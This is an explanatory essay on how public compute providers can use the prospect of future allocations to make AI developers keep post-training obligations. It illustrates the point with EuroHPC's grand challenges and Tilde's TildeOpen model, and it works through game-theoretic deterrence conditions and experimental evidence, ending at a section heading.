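# Future compute allocations as leverage over AI developers

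## Why the next allocation matters once compute has been spent

Compute is processing capacity for training or running AI models, which providers measure in chips, chip-hours or money. Training a large model takes more compute than most universities and small companies can afford, so several governments have built supercomputers and give developers time on them, usually with conditions. Some conditions apply while the developer is using the machine, such as keeping to the project it described or staying out of other users' accounts. Others apply afterwards, when the developer may have to publish the finished model, test it, report on what became of it, or prevent certain uses of it.

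Those later conditions are hard to enforce because the provider cannot take back a chip-hour once it has been used. Training produces a model, which is essentially a file of numbers called weights. The developer can copy that file to other machines, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training did, perhaps a few dozen chips according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Cutting off the developer's access to the supercomputer therefore does not take away the model. But the provider still controls future chip-hours, and it can make them conditional on how the developer behaved with the earlier ones.

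Working out when that threat has any force takes six terms.

- An *allocation* is a grant of a stated amount of compute for a stated period. The British state research funder, UKRI, offers one of 10,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour), which the winner must use within three months.
- A *staged allocation* reaches the developer in instalments, each after a review of what the developer did with the last. Britain's *AI Champions* competition follows this pattern with its funding, since only applicants who succeed in Phase 1 can apply for Phase 2.
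- *Escrow* means that a third party holds compute or money and releases it only once the developer has met stated conditions. A state might pay a cloud company for 2 million GPU hours and have it unlock the last half million when an outside tester has passed the model.
- A *breach* is a failure to keep a condition of an allocation, including one that applies after the compute has run. A developer that promised to publish its model and then sits on it is in breach, even if it used every chip-hour properly.
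- The *outside option* is the compute a developer could obtain elsewhere, and its cost, if the provider cut it off. For a start-up it might be renting the same chips from a cloud company at 2 euros an hour.
- *Renewal value* is what future allocations are worth to the developer above its outside option. If that start-up expects a million free hours next year and would otherwise rent them, its renewal value is 2 million euros, and it is zero if another government would give it the same hours free.

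### One allocation, from application to renewal

Tilde, a language-technology company in Latvia, went through the whole cycle between 2024 and 2026. Tilde says it became a winner of the Large AI Grand Challenge in June 2024. The European Commission ran this competition with the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers. Only small and medium-sized companies could enter. AI4Europe's *AI-BOOST > Large AI Grand Challenge* lists the prize as 250,000 euros and 2 million GPU hours, to be used within 12 months. Tilde's hours were on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. In return, each winner had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters (weights). According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, it then had to release the model under an open-source licence for non-commercial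 use or publish its research findings.

A provider has the most bargaining power before it awards compute, when it has promised nothing. Here, 94 proposals were competing for what began as four prizes, so the organisers could have set almost any condition. But this is also when a provider knows least about the applicants. In its ordinary call for AI projects that year, EuroHPC JU (2024) put each proposal through an administrative check, a technical assessment by the centre hosting the machine, and a review by two independent experts. The experts scored it from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of the work plan, and a proposal needed at least 3 on each and 10 in total. These scores measure a project's quality and feasibility, but they don't help predict whether the applicant will keep a promise a year later.

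A provider can still stop delivering compute after awarding it. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, say the university may suspend users who seem to be breaking the terms and end their access for a material breach. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the British minister Lloyd (2026) also listed withdrawing compute allocations among the possible consequences.

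A provider can no longer withhold chip-hours it has delivered. According to the log Tilde (2025) kept during the work, pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, began in mid-March 2025, was about a third complete by 15 April and half complete by 12 May, and was over by 16 July. If chip-hours were used in proportion to the text processed, a threat in mid-May to stop delivery covered about half as many hours as the same threat in March. The threat weakens at roughly that rate for a developer that could finish the run elsewhere, because it can take the partly trained model with it and buy only the remaining hours. An unfinished model is worth little to a developer with nowhere else to go, so the threat keeps most of its force until the last weeks of training and then drops to nothing.

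By the time Tilde's duty to release or publish fell due, the original 2 million hours gave the provider no leverage over the company, and only the next application could. Under EuroHPC JU's ordinary call, the lead researcher must submit a final report within three months of completing the allocation, and failure to do so "may disqualify" later proposals from any member of the research group. Applicants also promise not to use the project's results for military purposes. That promise has no end date, but the call requires no reports after the final one, so EuroHPC JU would have to learn of a military use two years later in some other way.

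Tilde received more compute before it released its model. Its log records a further 140,000 GPU hours on LUMI in late May 2025 and 1.2 million on JUPITER, a newer machine in Germany, in early June, while the first model was still in training. Together these allocations equal two-thirds of the prize. Tilde released the model, TildeOpen, later that year. According to LUMI, the licence is CC-BY-4.0, which also allows commercial use, something the competition did not require. Tilde therefore met its obligation, but this is weak evidence that it did so because of the prospect of renewal. It had already received a good part of the renewal, and it had its own reasons to make the model known because it intends to adapt it for business customers.

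It would also have been hard to say what counted as a breach. In the CORDIS account, winners "will have to" release their models or publish their research, but in an announcement on the LUMI site they are only "expected to". Under either wording, a winner could publish a paper and keep its weights private.

### Recurring duties and breaches that happen once

Some duties recur, such as a yearly report or a safety test for each new model. University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, which contains UKRI's grant terms for Isambard-AI, requires the university to supply information on the project's outputs and impacts during the grant and, if UKRI asks, for seven years after it ends. UKRI may also require an end-of-award report, and it will consider no further application from the grant holder while that report is overdue. The grant holder here is on the side of the university that hosts the machine,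 and the university binds the researchers who use it through its access terms. Withholding suits recurring duties well because the provider can lift the penalty when the grant holder submits the missing report, and impose it again if the grant holder fails the following year.

If a developer publishes weights it promised to withhold, nobody can reverse the publication. Sastry and colleagues note that people can keep copying and sharing research papers after the original site has taken them down, and the same is true of weights. The provider can refuse the developer all further compute, but this helps only if the prospect of refusal deters the developer from publishing. The developer must weigh a single gain against the loss of all later allocations, which it cannot regain by complying after it has published.

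Tilde had the opposite duty, to release a model to the public, and that made it easier to enforce. A developer with this duty can still repair most of the harm by releasing the model six months late, so a provider can sensibly withhold new compute hours until it does.

### Why compute lends itself to this

Sastry and colleagues credit T. Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to highlight the significance of compute for AI governance, but they worked the argument out in more detail. They found compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) for three reasons, which a highly concentrated chip supply chain reinforces. It is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 top-end chips draws more than 25 megawatts and fills a large building. It is quantifiable, since anyone can count chips and measure their speed. It is also excludable, since whoever holds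 a chip can disconnect a user, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. Once data and algorithms are published, nobody can cut off access to them, and many people can use them at once.

Conditional allocations depend mostly on compute being excludable, though its other properties help. Compute is quantifiable, so a provider can state an award as a number and split it into instalments. It is also detectable, which gives a provider some chance of noticing when a developer has large amounts of hardware elsewhere.

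Sastry and colleagues also proposed that regulators could reduce the flow of compute to developers likely to break rules, or do so "as a penalty for past violations", alongside ordinary civil and criminal penalties. In a footnote, they sketched a government reserve that would buy up advanced chips and review every six months how well measures against AI risks had worked. After a poor review, it might fill only half of each order and hold the other half for at least six more months. The reserve is meant to slow a whole field rather than discipline one developer, but it would release compute after a review, as in a staged allocation. They offered the reserve as an illustration and said they disagreed about which of their mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

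A provider can withhold chips much more easily than it can withhold the models trained on them. The 2024 paper rates compute high on excludability and trained models only medium. Once a developer has used its compute to train a model, the provider largely cannot withhold the result, so the paper's argument gives the provider leverage over the next allocation but very little over the last.

In newer work, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the argument and notes that large-scale public compute is no longer hypothetical, given American and European programmes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) agrees that governments can restrict access to compute but warns that the types of compute usable for AI development could change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that policies relying on these properties assume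 technical feasibility without demonstrating it. This objection applies mainly to controls on chips housed by someone else, since a provider that runs its own supercomputer needs no new technology to turn down an application. The warning about changing hardware is more serious here, because a developer that can train on cheaper or more ordinary machines has better alternatives and less to fear from a refusal.

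Refusing future compute also differs from a fine, a lawsuit or the recovery of past support, which target money or assets the developer already has. A developer that contests those remedies can usually force the provider to prove its case. A refusal withholds only compute the developer hoped to get, so it does not penalize a developer that wants no more. A provider can keep both kinds of remedy, as the University of Bristol does by reserving a right to sue for its losses separately from its right to end access.

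### How much a developer still needs

Whether future allocations work as leverage depends first on when a developer needs renewal enough to comply. Tilde still needed compute after its first model. It wanted the extra LUMI hours to train the model to follow instructions, and its chief executive said on LUMI's website that the machine would remain "just as important for the future". A prize-winner might say that out of politeness, but by April 2026 the company had used LUMI again to let the model handle texts eight times longer (Tilde, 2026). Price is part of the reason, since access through EuroHPC JU's calls is free, while Tilde's cash prize of 250,000 euros would have paid for 2 million GPU hours only if they cost 12.5 cents each. Renewal can also become more valuable as supply grows. According to *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), the British government has committed £1 billion to expanding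 the country's compute twenty-fold in five years, so a researcher who loses access there now may be giving up much larger allocations later. A company with its own data centres would be affected far less by the same loss.

The second question is when one large grant ends the leverage. The EU's next competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, is close to a pure example of such a grant. EuroHPC JU (2026) offered a single project up to 2.5% of its computing capacity for one year to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. The winner, named in the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), is a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, and its model is to be openly available. The prospect of more compute will give the consortium a reason to keep any duty that outlasts the year only if it wants to train a successor on the same machines. Germany's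 innovation agency SPRIND, by contrast, funds labs in two stages. According to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* (2026), a 24-month contest worth 125 million euros comes first, followed by up to 1 billion euros in funding for the three winning labs.

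## When losing the next allocation outweighs the gain from a breach

A developer that has already used its compute, and expects no lawsuit, will keep its promises about the finished model only if it would lose more than it would gain by breaking them. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) gives a general rule for agreements that no outsider enforces. Each party stops cooperating if, and only if, its immediate gain from stopping is larger than the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. For a developer, the gain from continuing is further allocations. The simplest case is a programme with no fixed end date, because the developer faces the same choice in every round.

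### Deriving the condition

Suppose a state gives a developer one allocation a year. Whether the developer complies depends on five quantities. The numbers here are only an example, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

- *v* is what a year's allocation is worth to the developer, here 100.
- *w* is the value of its outside option for a year. If the developer could rent equivalent chips for 40, it would get the same 100 of use and pay 40 for it, so *w* is 60.
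- *g* is what the developer gains from a breach. It gains this once.
- *p* is the probability that the provider detects the breach before the next award, here 0.5. The provider then excludes the developer permanently.
- *d* is the weight the developer puts on next year compared with this year, here 0.8. It combines ordinary discounting with the chance that the programme survives. A developer that values next year's dollar at 94 cents and gives the programme an 85% chance of continuing has a *d* of about 0.8.

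Each year in the programme leaves the developer better off by v − w, or 40, than it would be outside. Let V be the total value of that advantage, from this year onwards, to a developer that always complies. V is this year's advantage plus the same V a year later, weighted by d:

V = (v − w) + dV, so V = (v − w) / (1 − d) = 40 / 0.2 = 200.

In any given year, a developer that complies gets (v − w) + dV. A developer that breaches gets this year's advantage and g on top, but it keeps its future in the programme only if the provider misses the breach. Its total is (v − w) + g + d(1 − p)V. The breach therefore adds g and costs pdV, and the developer complies if

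g ≤ p × d × (v − w) / (1 − d).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.8 × 200 = 80. The threat deters breaches worth up to $80 million.

The limit is also 80 for a developer that plans to breach every year until the provider catches it. If each breach brings in 80, that plan is worth (40 + 80) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 200, the same as always complying.

Better inspection raises the limit in proportion to p, but only up to 160, which is everything the developer stands to lose from next year on. The threat therefore cannot deter a breach worth 200, even if the provider catches every breach. Late detection also weakens the threat, which matters for duties with no end date, such as EuroHPC JU's ban on military use. If detection takes two years longer than in the example, the developer receives two more allocations first, and the limit falls from 80 to 51.

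Doubts about the programme's survival weaken the leverage more than either. If a change of government gave the programme a 50% chance of surviving each year, d would drop to 0.47 and the limit to about 18. The developer's own prospects matter in the same way, since a start-up that may run out of cash before the next award has little reason to care about it.

### When the developer has somewhere else to go

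Suppose rental prices fall, so the developer can get the same chips elsewhere for 10 instead of 40. Its outside option rises to 90, its yearly advantage from the programme shrinks to 10, and the limit falls from 80 to 20. Deterrence has fallen by three-quarters, even though the provider offers the same amount of compute and the inspections and penalty have not changed.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied firms that promise high quality which customers cannot check before buying. They assumed that customers tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats once loses all future sales of high-quality goods. Even then, they found, firms always cheat at the ordinary competitive price, because honest sales at that price earn nothing above cost and a firm loses nothing when they stop. To prevent this, customers have to pay a premium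 above cost, which Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money". A state that sells compute at the market price is in the same position as customers who pay no premium. Its buyers can go elsewhere on equal terms, unless chips are so scarce that nobody else will sell them any.

Their condition is the one derived above with p equal to 1. At an interest rate of 5%, a firm in their model stays honest as long as a period of cheating earns less than 21 times as much as a period of honest trade. The developer in the example breaches once that ratio passes 3, which happens when a breach adds more than 80 to the 40 it earns in an honest year. Its threshold is lower because the provider misses half of all breaches and the developer has doubts about later rounds.

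If a developer's alternatives improve, the provider could respond by offering a larger allocation. Klein and Leffler noted that a higher price also increases the gain from cheating, but showed that under fairly general conditions the loss from being caught eventually grows faster. With compute, whether a larger allocation helps depends on what happens to the developer's outside option. Suppose a breach is always worth 80% of an allocation, because more compute produces a more valuable model. If the provider raises the allocation from 100 to 150 and the outside option stays at 60, a breach is worth 120, well below the limit of 180, so the developer complies. But a developer with a better model may also find it easier to attract investors who will buy it chips. If its outside option rises in proportion, to 90, the limit is only 120, the same as the value of a breach, and the provider has provided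 50% more compute without gaining any margin.

A provider has more leverage when the developer has made investments that are worth little outside their relationship. Klein and Leffler give the example of a franchiser that owns the land under a franchisee's shop, so a franchisee that loses the franchise also loses what it spent on fixtures. A developer that has spent a year fitting its software to one supercomputer is in a similar position, because moving would take time and money, which lowers *w*. Klein and Leffler also warn that such an arrangement may tempt the franchiser to cheat, and a compute provider could likewise exploit a developer that cannot easily leave.

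The provider's temptation to break its promises also limits what it can offer. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, studied agreements that both parties keep because they want to continue dealing with each other, including those where no court could check performance. He showed that the future value of the relationship limits the rewards that the parties can credibly promise. The more generous the renewal a state offers, the more it saves by refusing it once the developer has complied, and a developer that foresees this will discount the promise. Levin also found that the best agreements can often use the same terms in every period, which partly justifies using an example in which every year looks alike.

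The provider has to guess *w*. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyses a case in which the party that promises payment knows its own outside option and the other party does not. If the promising party also has the bargaining power, it wants to make its outside option look worse than it is, because its promises then give stronger incentives, and later to break those promises. An applicant for compute has a comparable motive to understate its alternatives. If the provider believes that the applicant has no other source of compute, it will expect the threat of exclusion to work and may see less need for inspections. A developer with an undisclosed cloud contract would then be the most likely to breach.

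### Exclusion for a limited time

Few providers would want to ban a capable developer for ever. If exclusion lasts two years, the developer loses its advantage of 40 in each of them and then returns. The limit becomes

p × (d + d²) × (v − w) = 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.64) × 40 = 28.8,

a little over a third of what permanent exclusion achieves. Longer exclusions add a further power of d for each year.

| Length of exclusion | Largest breach deterred ($ million) |
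|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 |
| 2 years | 28.8 |
| 5 years | 53.8 |
| 10 years | 71.4 |
| Permanent | 80 |

A five-year ban has two-thirds of the deterrent effect of a permanent one, because the developer gives little weight to allocations that are far off and may never come. A provider that finds permanent bans politically impossible could therefore still deter breaches fairly well with a long ban. A ban of one or two years is a weak deterrent, particularly against a breach such as publishing weights, where the developer keeps its gain after the ban ends.

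When a developer can still perform a duty late, a block that lasts until it does so works better than one with a fixed term. UKRI blocks grant holders with overdue reports until they submit them, so a holder that never submits faces the full permanent loss. The detection rate is also close to 1, because the funder knows which reports it has received. In the example, a developer would then accept a reporting duty costing it up to 160, far more than any report is likely to cost.

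### Excluding a developer that complied

So far we have assumed that the provider may miss breaches but never punishes anyone for a breach that did not happen. Real reviewers will sometimes punish winners who complied. With a duty as loosely worded as Tilde's, a reviewer and a winner could disagree in good faith about whether the winner had met it.

Let *f* be the probability that the provider wrongly excludes a compliant developer in a given year, and let *p* now be the probability that it excludes one that has breached, for whatever reason. A compliant developer can no longer count on staying, so its place in the programme is worth less:

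V = (v − w) + d(1 − f)V, so V = (v − w) / (1 − d(1 − f)).

Complying brings (v − w) + d(1 − f)V, and breaching brings (v − w) + g + d(1 − p)V. The developer complies if g is no larger than the difference between the two futures:

g ≤ d(p − f)V.

With f at 10%, V falls from 200 to 40 / 0.28, or about 143, and the limit falls from 80 to 0.8 × 0.4 × 143, or about 46. Wrongful exclusion lowers the limit in two ways. It reduces the value of staying in the programme, and it reduces how much good behaviour improves the chance of staying.

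This gives a provider reason to be careful about tightening its reviews. Suppose a stricter review catches 90% of breaches instead of 50% but wrongly excludes 30% of compliant developers instead of 10%. The limit falls slightly, to about 44, and the provider loses three times as many compliant developers.

An appeal procedure can strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on how many guilty developers it clears along with the innocent. Suppose appeals cut wrongful exclusions from 10% to 2% and only reduce p, the chance that a guilty developer is excluded, from 50% to 45%. The largest gain from a breach that the threat of exclusion can deter then rises from 46 to about 64. If appeals instead halve both rates, to 5% and 25%, that limit falls from 46 to about 27.

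Making exclusion temporary reduces the harm from mistakes but weakens deterrence. With a two-year exclusion and the original error rates, a place in the programme is worth about 175 to a compliant developer, up from 143 under a permanent ban, but the threat deters only breaches that would gain the developer up to about 20. Levin found that when the party paying for performance can judge it only subjectively, the best agreements end the relationship after a poor result, even though this sometimes destroys a relationship worth having. Providers with clear duties and outside testers can avoid some of that waste.

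Every figure above depends on the provider making a credible threat, one it would still want to carry out after a breach, but many providers don't make such threats.

### A promise of cheaper loans

People do not necessarily respond to future rewards as the condition assumes. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) reports a field test with one of South Africa's biggest micro-lenders, which made unsecured loans to the working poor at around 200% annual interest. The median loan was $150, about a third of the median borrower's monthly income, and most loans ran for four months. In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and offered them loans at randomly chosen interest rates. Of these, 5,028 applied and 4,348 received a loan.

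The lender told a randomly chosen 47% of the borrowers that they would keep their low rate on all further loans for a year, provided they stayed in good standing. The others had it for the current loan only. Branch managers announced this after the borrower had completed the paperwork, so the promise could not have attracted more reliable people or changed the size of anyone's loan. Any difference in repayment had to come from how borrowers behaved afterwards. The rates averaged 3.5 percentage points a month below the lender's normal ones, which saved a borrower who owed the full $150 about $5 a month. Based on the lender's records, more than half of its borrowers would probably come back within a year.

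Borrowers who were promised a future discount defaulted 13 to 21% less than the average, depending on the measure. For example, about 12% of all loans ended up with three or more months of payments overdue, and the promise lowered that share by 2.5 percentage points. Each percentage point of future discount reduced default by roughly 4%. A lower rate on the current loan had a much smaller effect, which was at most marginally significant.

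The promise raised *v* and left *w* and *p* unchanged, so the experiment isolated the effect of *v*. A lender sees every missed payment, so the results don't show how a future reward affects breaches that a provider might overlook. The comparison group also had incentives to repay. The lender reported all defaulters to credit bureaus, pursued them by phone, and could take them to court or have their wages docked. It also routinely gave good payers lower prices and larger loans. Karlan and Zinman therefore measured the effect of adding another future reward to these incentives, and most of the default remained.

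It is hard to say whether an AI company would respond more or less strongly than these borrowers did. It might respond more strongly because a developer normally chooses whether to publish a model, whereas some borrowers miss payments because they have no money, which better future terms can't change. It might respond less strongly because several cloud providers may be competing for its business, while these borrowers generally had no access to banks. A breach could also bring a company far more, relative to its next allocation, than a borrower gains by keeping $150. The experiment is good evidence that better future terms improve conduct, but its percentages are specific to one loan market, as Karlan and Zinman say.

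### Laboratory markets with better and worse alternatives

The effect of the outside option is harder to isolate in the field, because nobody can randomly assign a company its alternatives, but economists can come close in a laboratory. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, set up markets in which one side paid first and then had to trust the other. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011), in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, ran the same markets with the balance of supply and demand reversed. The two experiments involved a total of 493 students in Zurich.

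Students played either firms or workers, which the instructions called buyers and sellers. In each of 15 rounds, a firm offered a wage between 1 and 100 points and asked for a level of effort between 1 and 10. A worker who accepted was guaranteed the wage and then chose how much effort to give. Each unit of effort earned the firm 10 points, while raising effort from 1 to 10 cost the worker 18 points in total. The worker was in much the same position as a developer that has used its compute and must decide whether to keep its side of the bargain.

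In the first market, 10 workers competed for places at 7 firms, so three went without work each round and received only 5 points. In the second, 10 firms competed for 7 workers, and anyone who lost a job could expect to find another. In some sessions, participants kept the same identification number throughout, so a firm could rehire a worker who had done well and drop one who hadn't. In others, the computer shuffled the numbers every round, which prevented firms and workers from building relationships.

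| Market | Could a firm recognise and rehire a worker? | Average effort | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 workers, 7 firms | Yes | 6.9 | 40.1 |
| 10 workers, 7 firms | No | 3.3 | 24.3 |
| 7 workers, 10 firms | Yes | 6.7 | 54.2 |
| 7 workers, 10 firms | No | 4.9 | 41.6 |

When jobs were scarce, workers put in more than twice as much effort when rehiring was possible. The possibility of rehiring was still an imperfect substitute for enforcement. Average effort in the same market was 9.3 in another version, where the computer made workers deliver the effort they had agreed to.

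The second market is more instructive for compute. Firms there also rewarded effort with renewed offers and higher wages, but these rewards mattered less to workers. Firms with an existing worker offered on average 23.5 points more than the public wage in the first market and only 14.6 more in the second. This premium is the experiment's closest equivalent to v − w. Workers accepted 98% of renewal offers when jobs were scarce and 72% when they were plentiful. Relationships of six rounds or more accounted for 45% of trades in the first market and 23% in the second, but results varied so much between sessions that the overall difference in repeat dealing was not statistically significant.

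However, average effort hardly fell, which seems to count against the condition. The sessions with shuffled numbers help explain why effort held up. Being able to rehire added 3.6 points of effort when jobs were scarce and 1.8 when they were plentiful, so the prospect of future dealings had about half as much effect. Brown and colleagues think fairness made up the difference. Competition pushed wages up, and many workers responded to a generous wage with more effort even when they would never meet the firm again. The higher wages reduced firms' average profit per trade from 29 points to 13.

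A provider should be wary of counting on that second mechanism. Some students will return a favour at their own expense, but a company with shareholders and a competitor a few months behind may not, even if its chief executive feels grateful. Without gratitude, the provider is left with the prospect of renewal, which is the weaker incentive. The stakes were also small, at about $20 an hour, and each firm learned exactly how much effort it had received. As with the South African loans, detection was certain and wrongful punishment could happen only if a firm chose it, so the parts of the condition that depend on *p* and *f* are supported only by arithmetic.

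In a related experiment, *Institutions and Contract Enforcement*, Falk, Huffman and MacLeod introduced barriers to dismissal into a market of this kind. They found that workers' performance fell sharply because firms could no longer threaten to fire them as freely. Firms also relied more on one-off hiring. These results support the earlier worry about appeals that make it hard for a compute provider to exclude any developer, guilty or innocent.

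The laboratory markets also differ from the condition because everyone knew that the fifteenth round would be the last. In the markets where firms could rehire, workers' effort rose gradually for most of the session and then dropped in the final rounds. The drop was earlier and larger where workers had better alternatives.

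## One large grant compared with equal and growing instalments

The workers in Brown and colleagues' laboratory markets reduced their effort as the fifteenth and last round approached. A compute programme with a fixed budget also has a last allocation, and everyone can estimate when it will come. The provider cannot increase the total, but it can choose how to divide it.

Suppose that such a programme is worth 200 to a developer above its outside option, again in millions of dollars. After any instalment, the developer may have the chance of a breach worth 30. The provider has a 50% chance of detecting the breach before the next instalment, a year later, and then cancels all the instalments that remain. The developer values next year's dollar at 90 cents. By breaching, it therefore risks half the discounted value of whatever it has yet to receive. After the third of five instalments of 40,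 that is

0.5 × (0.9 × 40 + 0.81 × 40) = 34.2.

The table gives the same figure, the expected loss from a breach in millions of dollars, after each instalment.

| How the provider divides 200 | After 1st | After 2nd | After 3rd | After 4th | After 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grant of 200 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 61.9 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 18 | 0 |
| 10, 20, 30, 50, 90 | 68.9 | 66.6 | 59 | 40.5 | 0 |

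After a single grant, the developer has no further compute to lose, so the grant deters no breach. Five equal instalments deter a breach worth 30 to the developer after each of the first three instalments, but not after the fourth. Growing instalments deter the same breach until the developer has received the last one.

The size of the last instalment matters most, because after the second-to-last the provider has nothing else left to withhold. It must be worth at least 67, since 0.5 × 0.9 × 67 is just over 30. Four instalments of 33 followed by one of 68 would therefore deter the breach for as long as the steeper schedule does. Dividing the total into a larger number of equal instalments gives the provider more reviews but makes the last instalment smaller. In this example, two or three equal instalments deter the breach until the final one is delivered, and four or more do not.

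These figures leave out what the developer could gain from later breaches, which matters for some duties. Suppose each instalment pays for a new model, and the developer could commit a separate breach with each model. If the provider excluded the developer after the fourth instalment, the developer would lose both the fifth instalment and the chance to commit an unpunished breach with the fifth model. With equal instalments, this would raise the amount at stake after the fourth from 18 to 31.5, just enough to deter a breach, but the developer would be complying in the fourth year partly to keep the chance to commit a breach in the fifth.

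### When everyone knows the end date

A developer can publish a model's weights only once, but it can choose when. If it publishes after the fourth equal instalment, it gains 30 and loses 18 on average, a net gain of 12. If it waits a year and publishes after the fifth, it gains 30 and loses nothing, which is worth 27 to it now. So it waits, although the threat of losing 18 would not have been enough by itself to outweigh the gain of 30.

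Instalments therefore only delay breaches of this kind. A developer with a single grant publishes at once, while one with five yearly instalments keeps its promise for four years and then publishes. That delay may be enough for the provider if models age quickly. If the weights lose half their value to the developer every year, a breach worth 30 after the first instalment is worth less than 2 after the fifth. Delay is much less useful for a duty meant to hold indefinitely, such as EuroHPC JU's ban on military use.

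Backward induction, a standard argument in game theory, predicts that the programme will never begin. The developer has nothing to lose after the fifth instalment, so it will breach then. A state that foresees this will withhold the fifth. That makes the fourth instalment the last, so the developer will breach after that one, and the state will withhold it too. The same reasoning rules out the third, second and first. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, applied this reasoning to companies investing in countries that might seize their assets. They argued that if there were a final period, the country would certainly seize the investment in it, and a company that knew this would not invest.

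The chain depends on the state refusing to deliver the last instalment because it expects a breach. A state might deliver it anyway, because a contract commits it to supply any developer with a clean record, or because it wants the final model more than it fears the breach. The developer then still has the fifth instalment to lose after receiving the fourth, and the state keeps its leverage until it delivers the fifth. The table assumes that the state will deliver the last instalment. Growing instalments are particularly vulnerable without that commitment, because so much of their deterrent effect comes from the last one.

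A provider can also accidentally end its leverage early by cutting a developer off permanently. Thomas and Worrall give the example of Sri Lanka, which nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three foreign oil companies in 1962. The United States suspended its aid the next year, as an American law required. Having already lost the aid, Sri Lanka "had nothing further to lose" and went on to nationalise almost all the other petroleum marketing facilities. A developer with several duties is in the same position once the provider permanently excludes it for breaking one. If the developer still holds unpublished weights, a suspension it can end by complying gives it a reason to keep them private, which a permanent ban would remove.

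### Known and uncertain endings in the laboratory

Economists have used the prisoner's dilemma many times to test whether people reason by backward induction. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games with known and uncertain endings, using 390 students in Los Angeles. In some sessions, a randomly chosen student rolled a four-sided die after each round, and the game had a three-in-four chance of continuing, so it lasted four rounds on average. In other sessions, everyone knew that the game would last exactly four rounds.

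Once players had some practice, 46.2% cooperated in the first round when the end was uncertain and 34.6% when it was known. By the fourth round, the rates were 34.6% and 10.6%. The 10.6% is close to the 9 to 10% that Dal Bó found among students who played a single round. Cooperation over the whole game fell from 32% in students' first game to 21% in their tenth when the end was known, but rose from 40% to 46% when it was uncertain.

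Leverage therefore disappeared almost completely in a known last round, as the table assumes. But about a third of players still cooperated at the start of games with a known end, although backward induction predicts that nobody would. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel examined whether more practice would remove this early cooperation. They re-analysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which most students played 30 games, each with a new random partner. Every game had a known length of four or eight rounds, and the temptation to defect was either small or large.

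They also adapted a measure of how risky it is to cooperate. Suppose a player's partner either always defects or cooperates until somebody defects. The measure is the minimum probability the player must assign to the second type for adopting that same strategy to do as well as always defecting. In the table below, a low figure means a player needs little trust to begin cooperating.

| Game | Trust needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 and 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 1–15 and 16–30 |
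|---|---|---|---|
| 8 rounds, small temptation | 19% | 79.7%, then 88.2% | 9.0%, then 3.0% |
| 8 rounds, large temptation | 41% | 49.3%, then 57.1% | 7.9%, then 4.0% |
| 4 rounds, small temptation | 41% | 49.0%, then 45.2% | 10.4%, then 3.8% |
| 4 rounds, large temptation | 100% | 29.1%, then 19.5% | 4.1%, then 3.2% |

As students gained experience with the first game listed, they cooperated more at the start of each game and less at the end. They were learning to cooperate up to a certain round and defect from then on. Among pairs that began by cooperating, the most common round for the first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Cooperation was unravelling as the theory predicts, but very slowly. When Embrey and colleagues used each student's choices to simulate much longer play, some early cooperation survived even after 1,000 games. In their other three games,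 simulated cooperation soon fell below 10%.

In the two middle rows, one game was twice as long as the other, but both required the same amount of trust, and students began by cooperating at similar rates. A longer game seems to help mainly by making cooperation worth more, and much less because people cannot think eight steps ahead. By the same logic, a state that splits the same budget into eight instalments instead of four shouldn't expect better conduct merely because the developer has more steps to reason through.

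A company goes through such a programme once or twice, so it has little chance to learn by repetition, but it can pay people to read the contract and notice the last payment. It may also keep its promises early on for a strategic reason. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, a 1982 paper, showed that uncertainty about the other player's motives can explain cooperation in games with a known end. If the state thinks a developer might be one that keeps its word, a developer that intends to breach at the end has a reason to appear trustworthy until then. Several years of good conduct are then poor evidence of what it will do after the last instalment.

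The obvious remedy is to leave the end open. In the example, a one-in-three chance of a further grant, worth 200, a year after the last instalment would put 0.5 × 0.9 × 200 / 3 = 30 at stake, just enough to deter the breach. A vague possibility of future funding would not be enough. Dal Bó tested two versions of the game with a 50% chance of continuing after each round. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds when the payoffs made continued cooperation worthwhile for players who cared only about money, and in 3% when the payoffs did not. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave each student between 23 and 77 games with uncertain endings. Cooperation fell to low levels with experience when it could not be profitable. According to a working-paper version of the study, experienced players often failed to achieve cooperation even when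 it could be profitable.

### The case for back-loading

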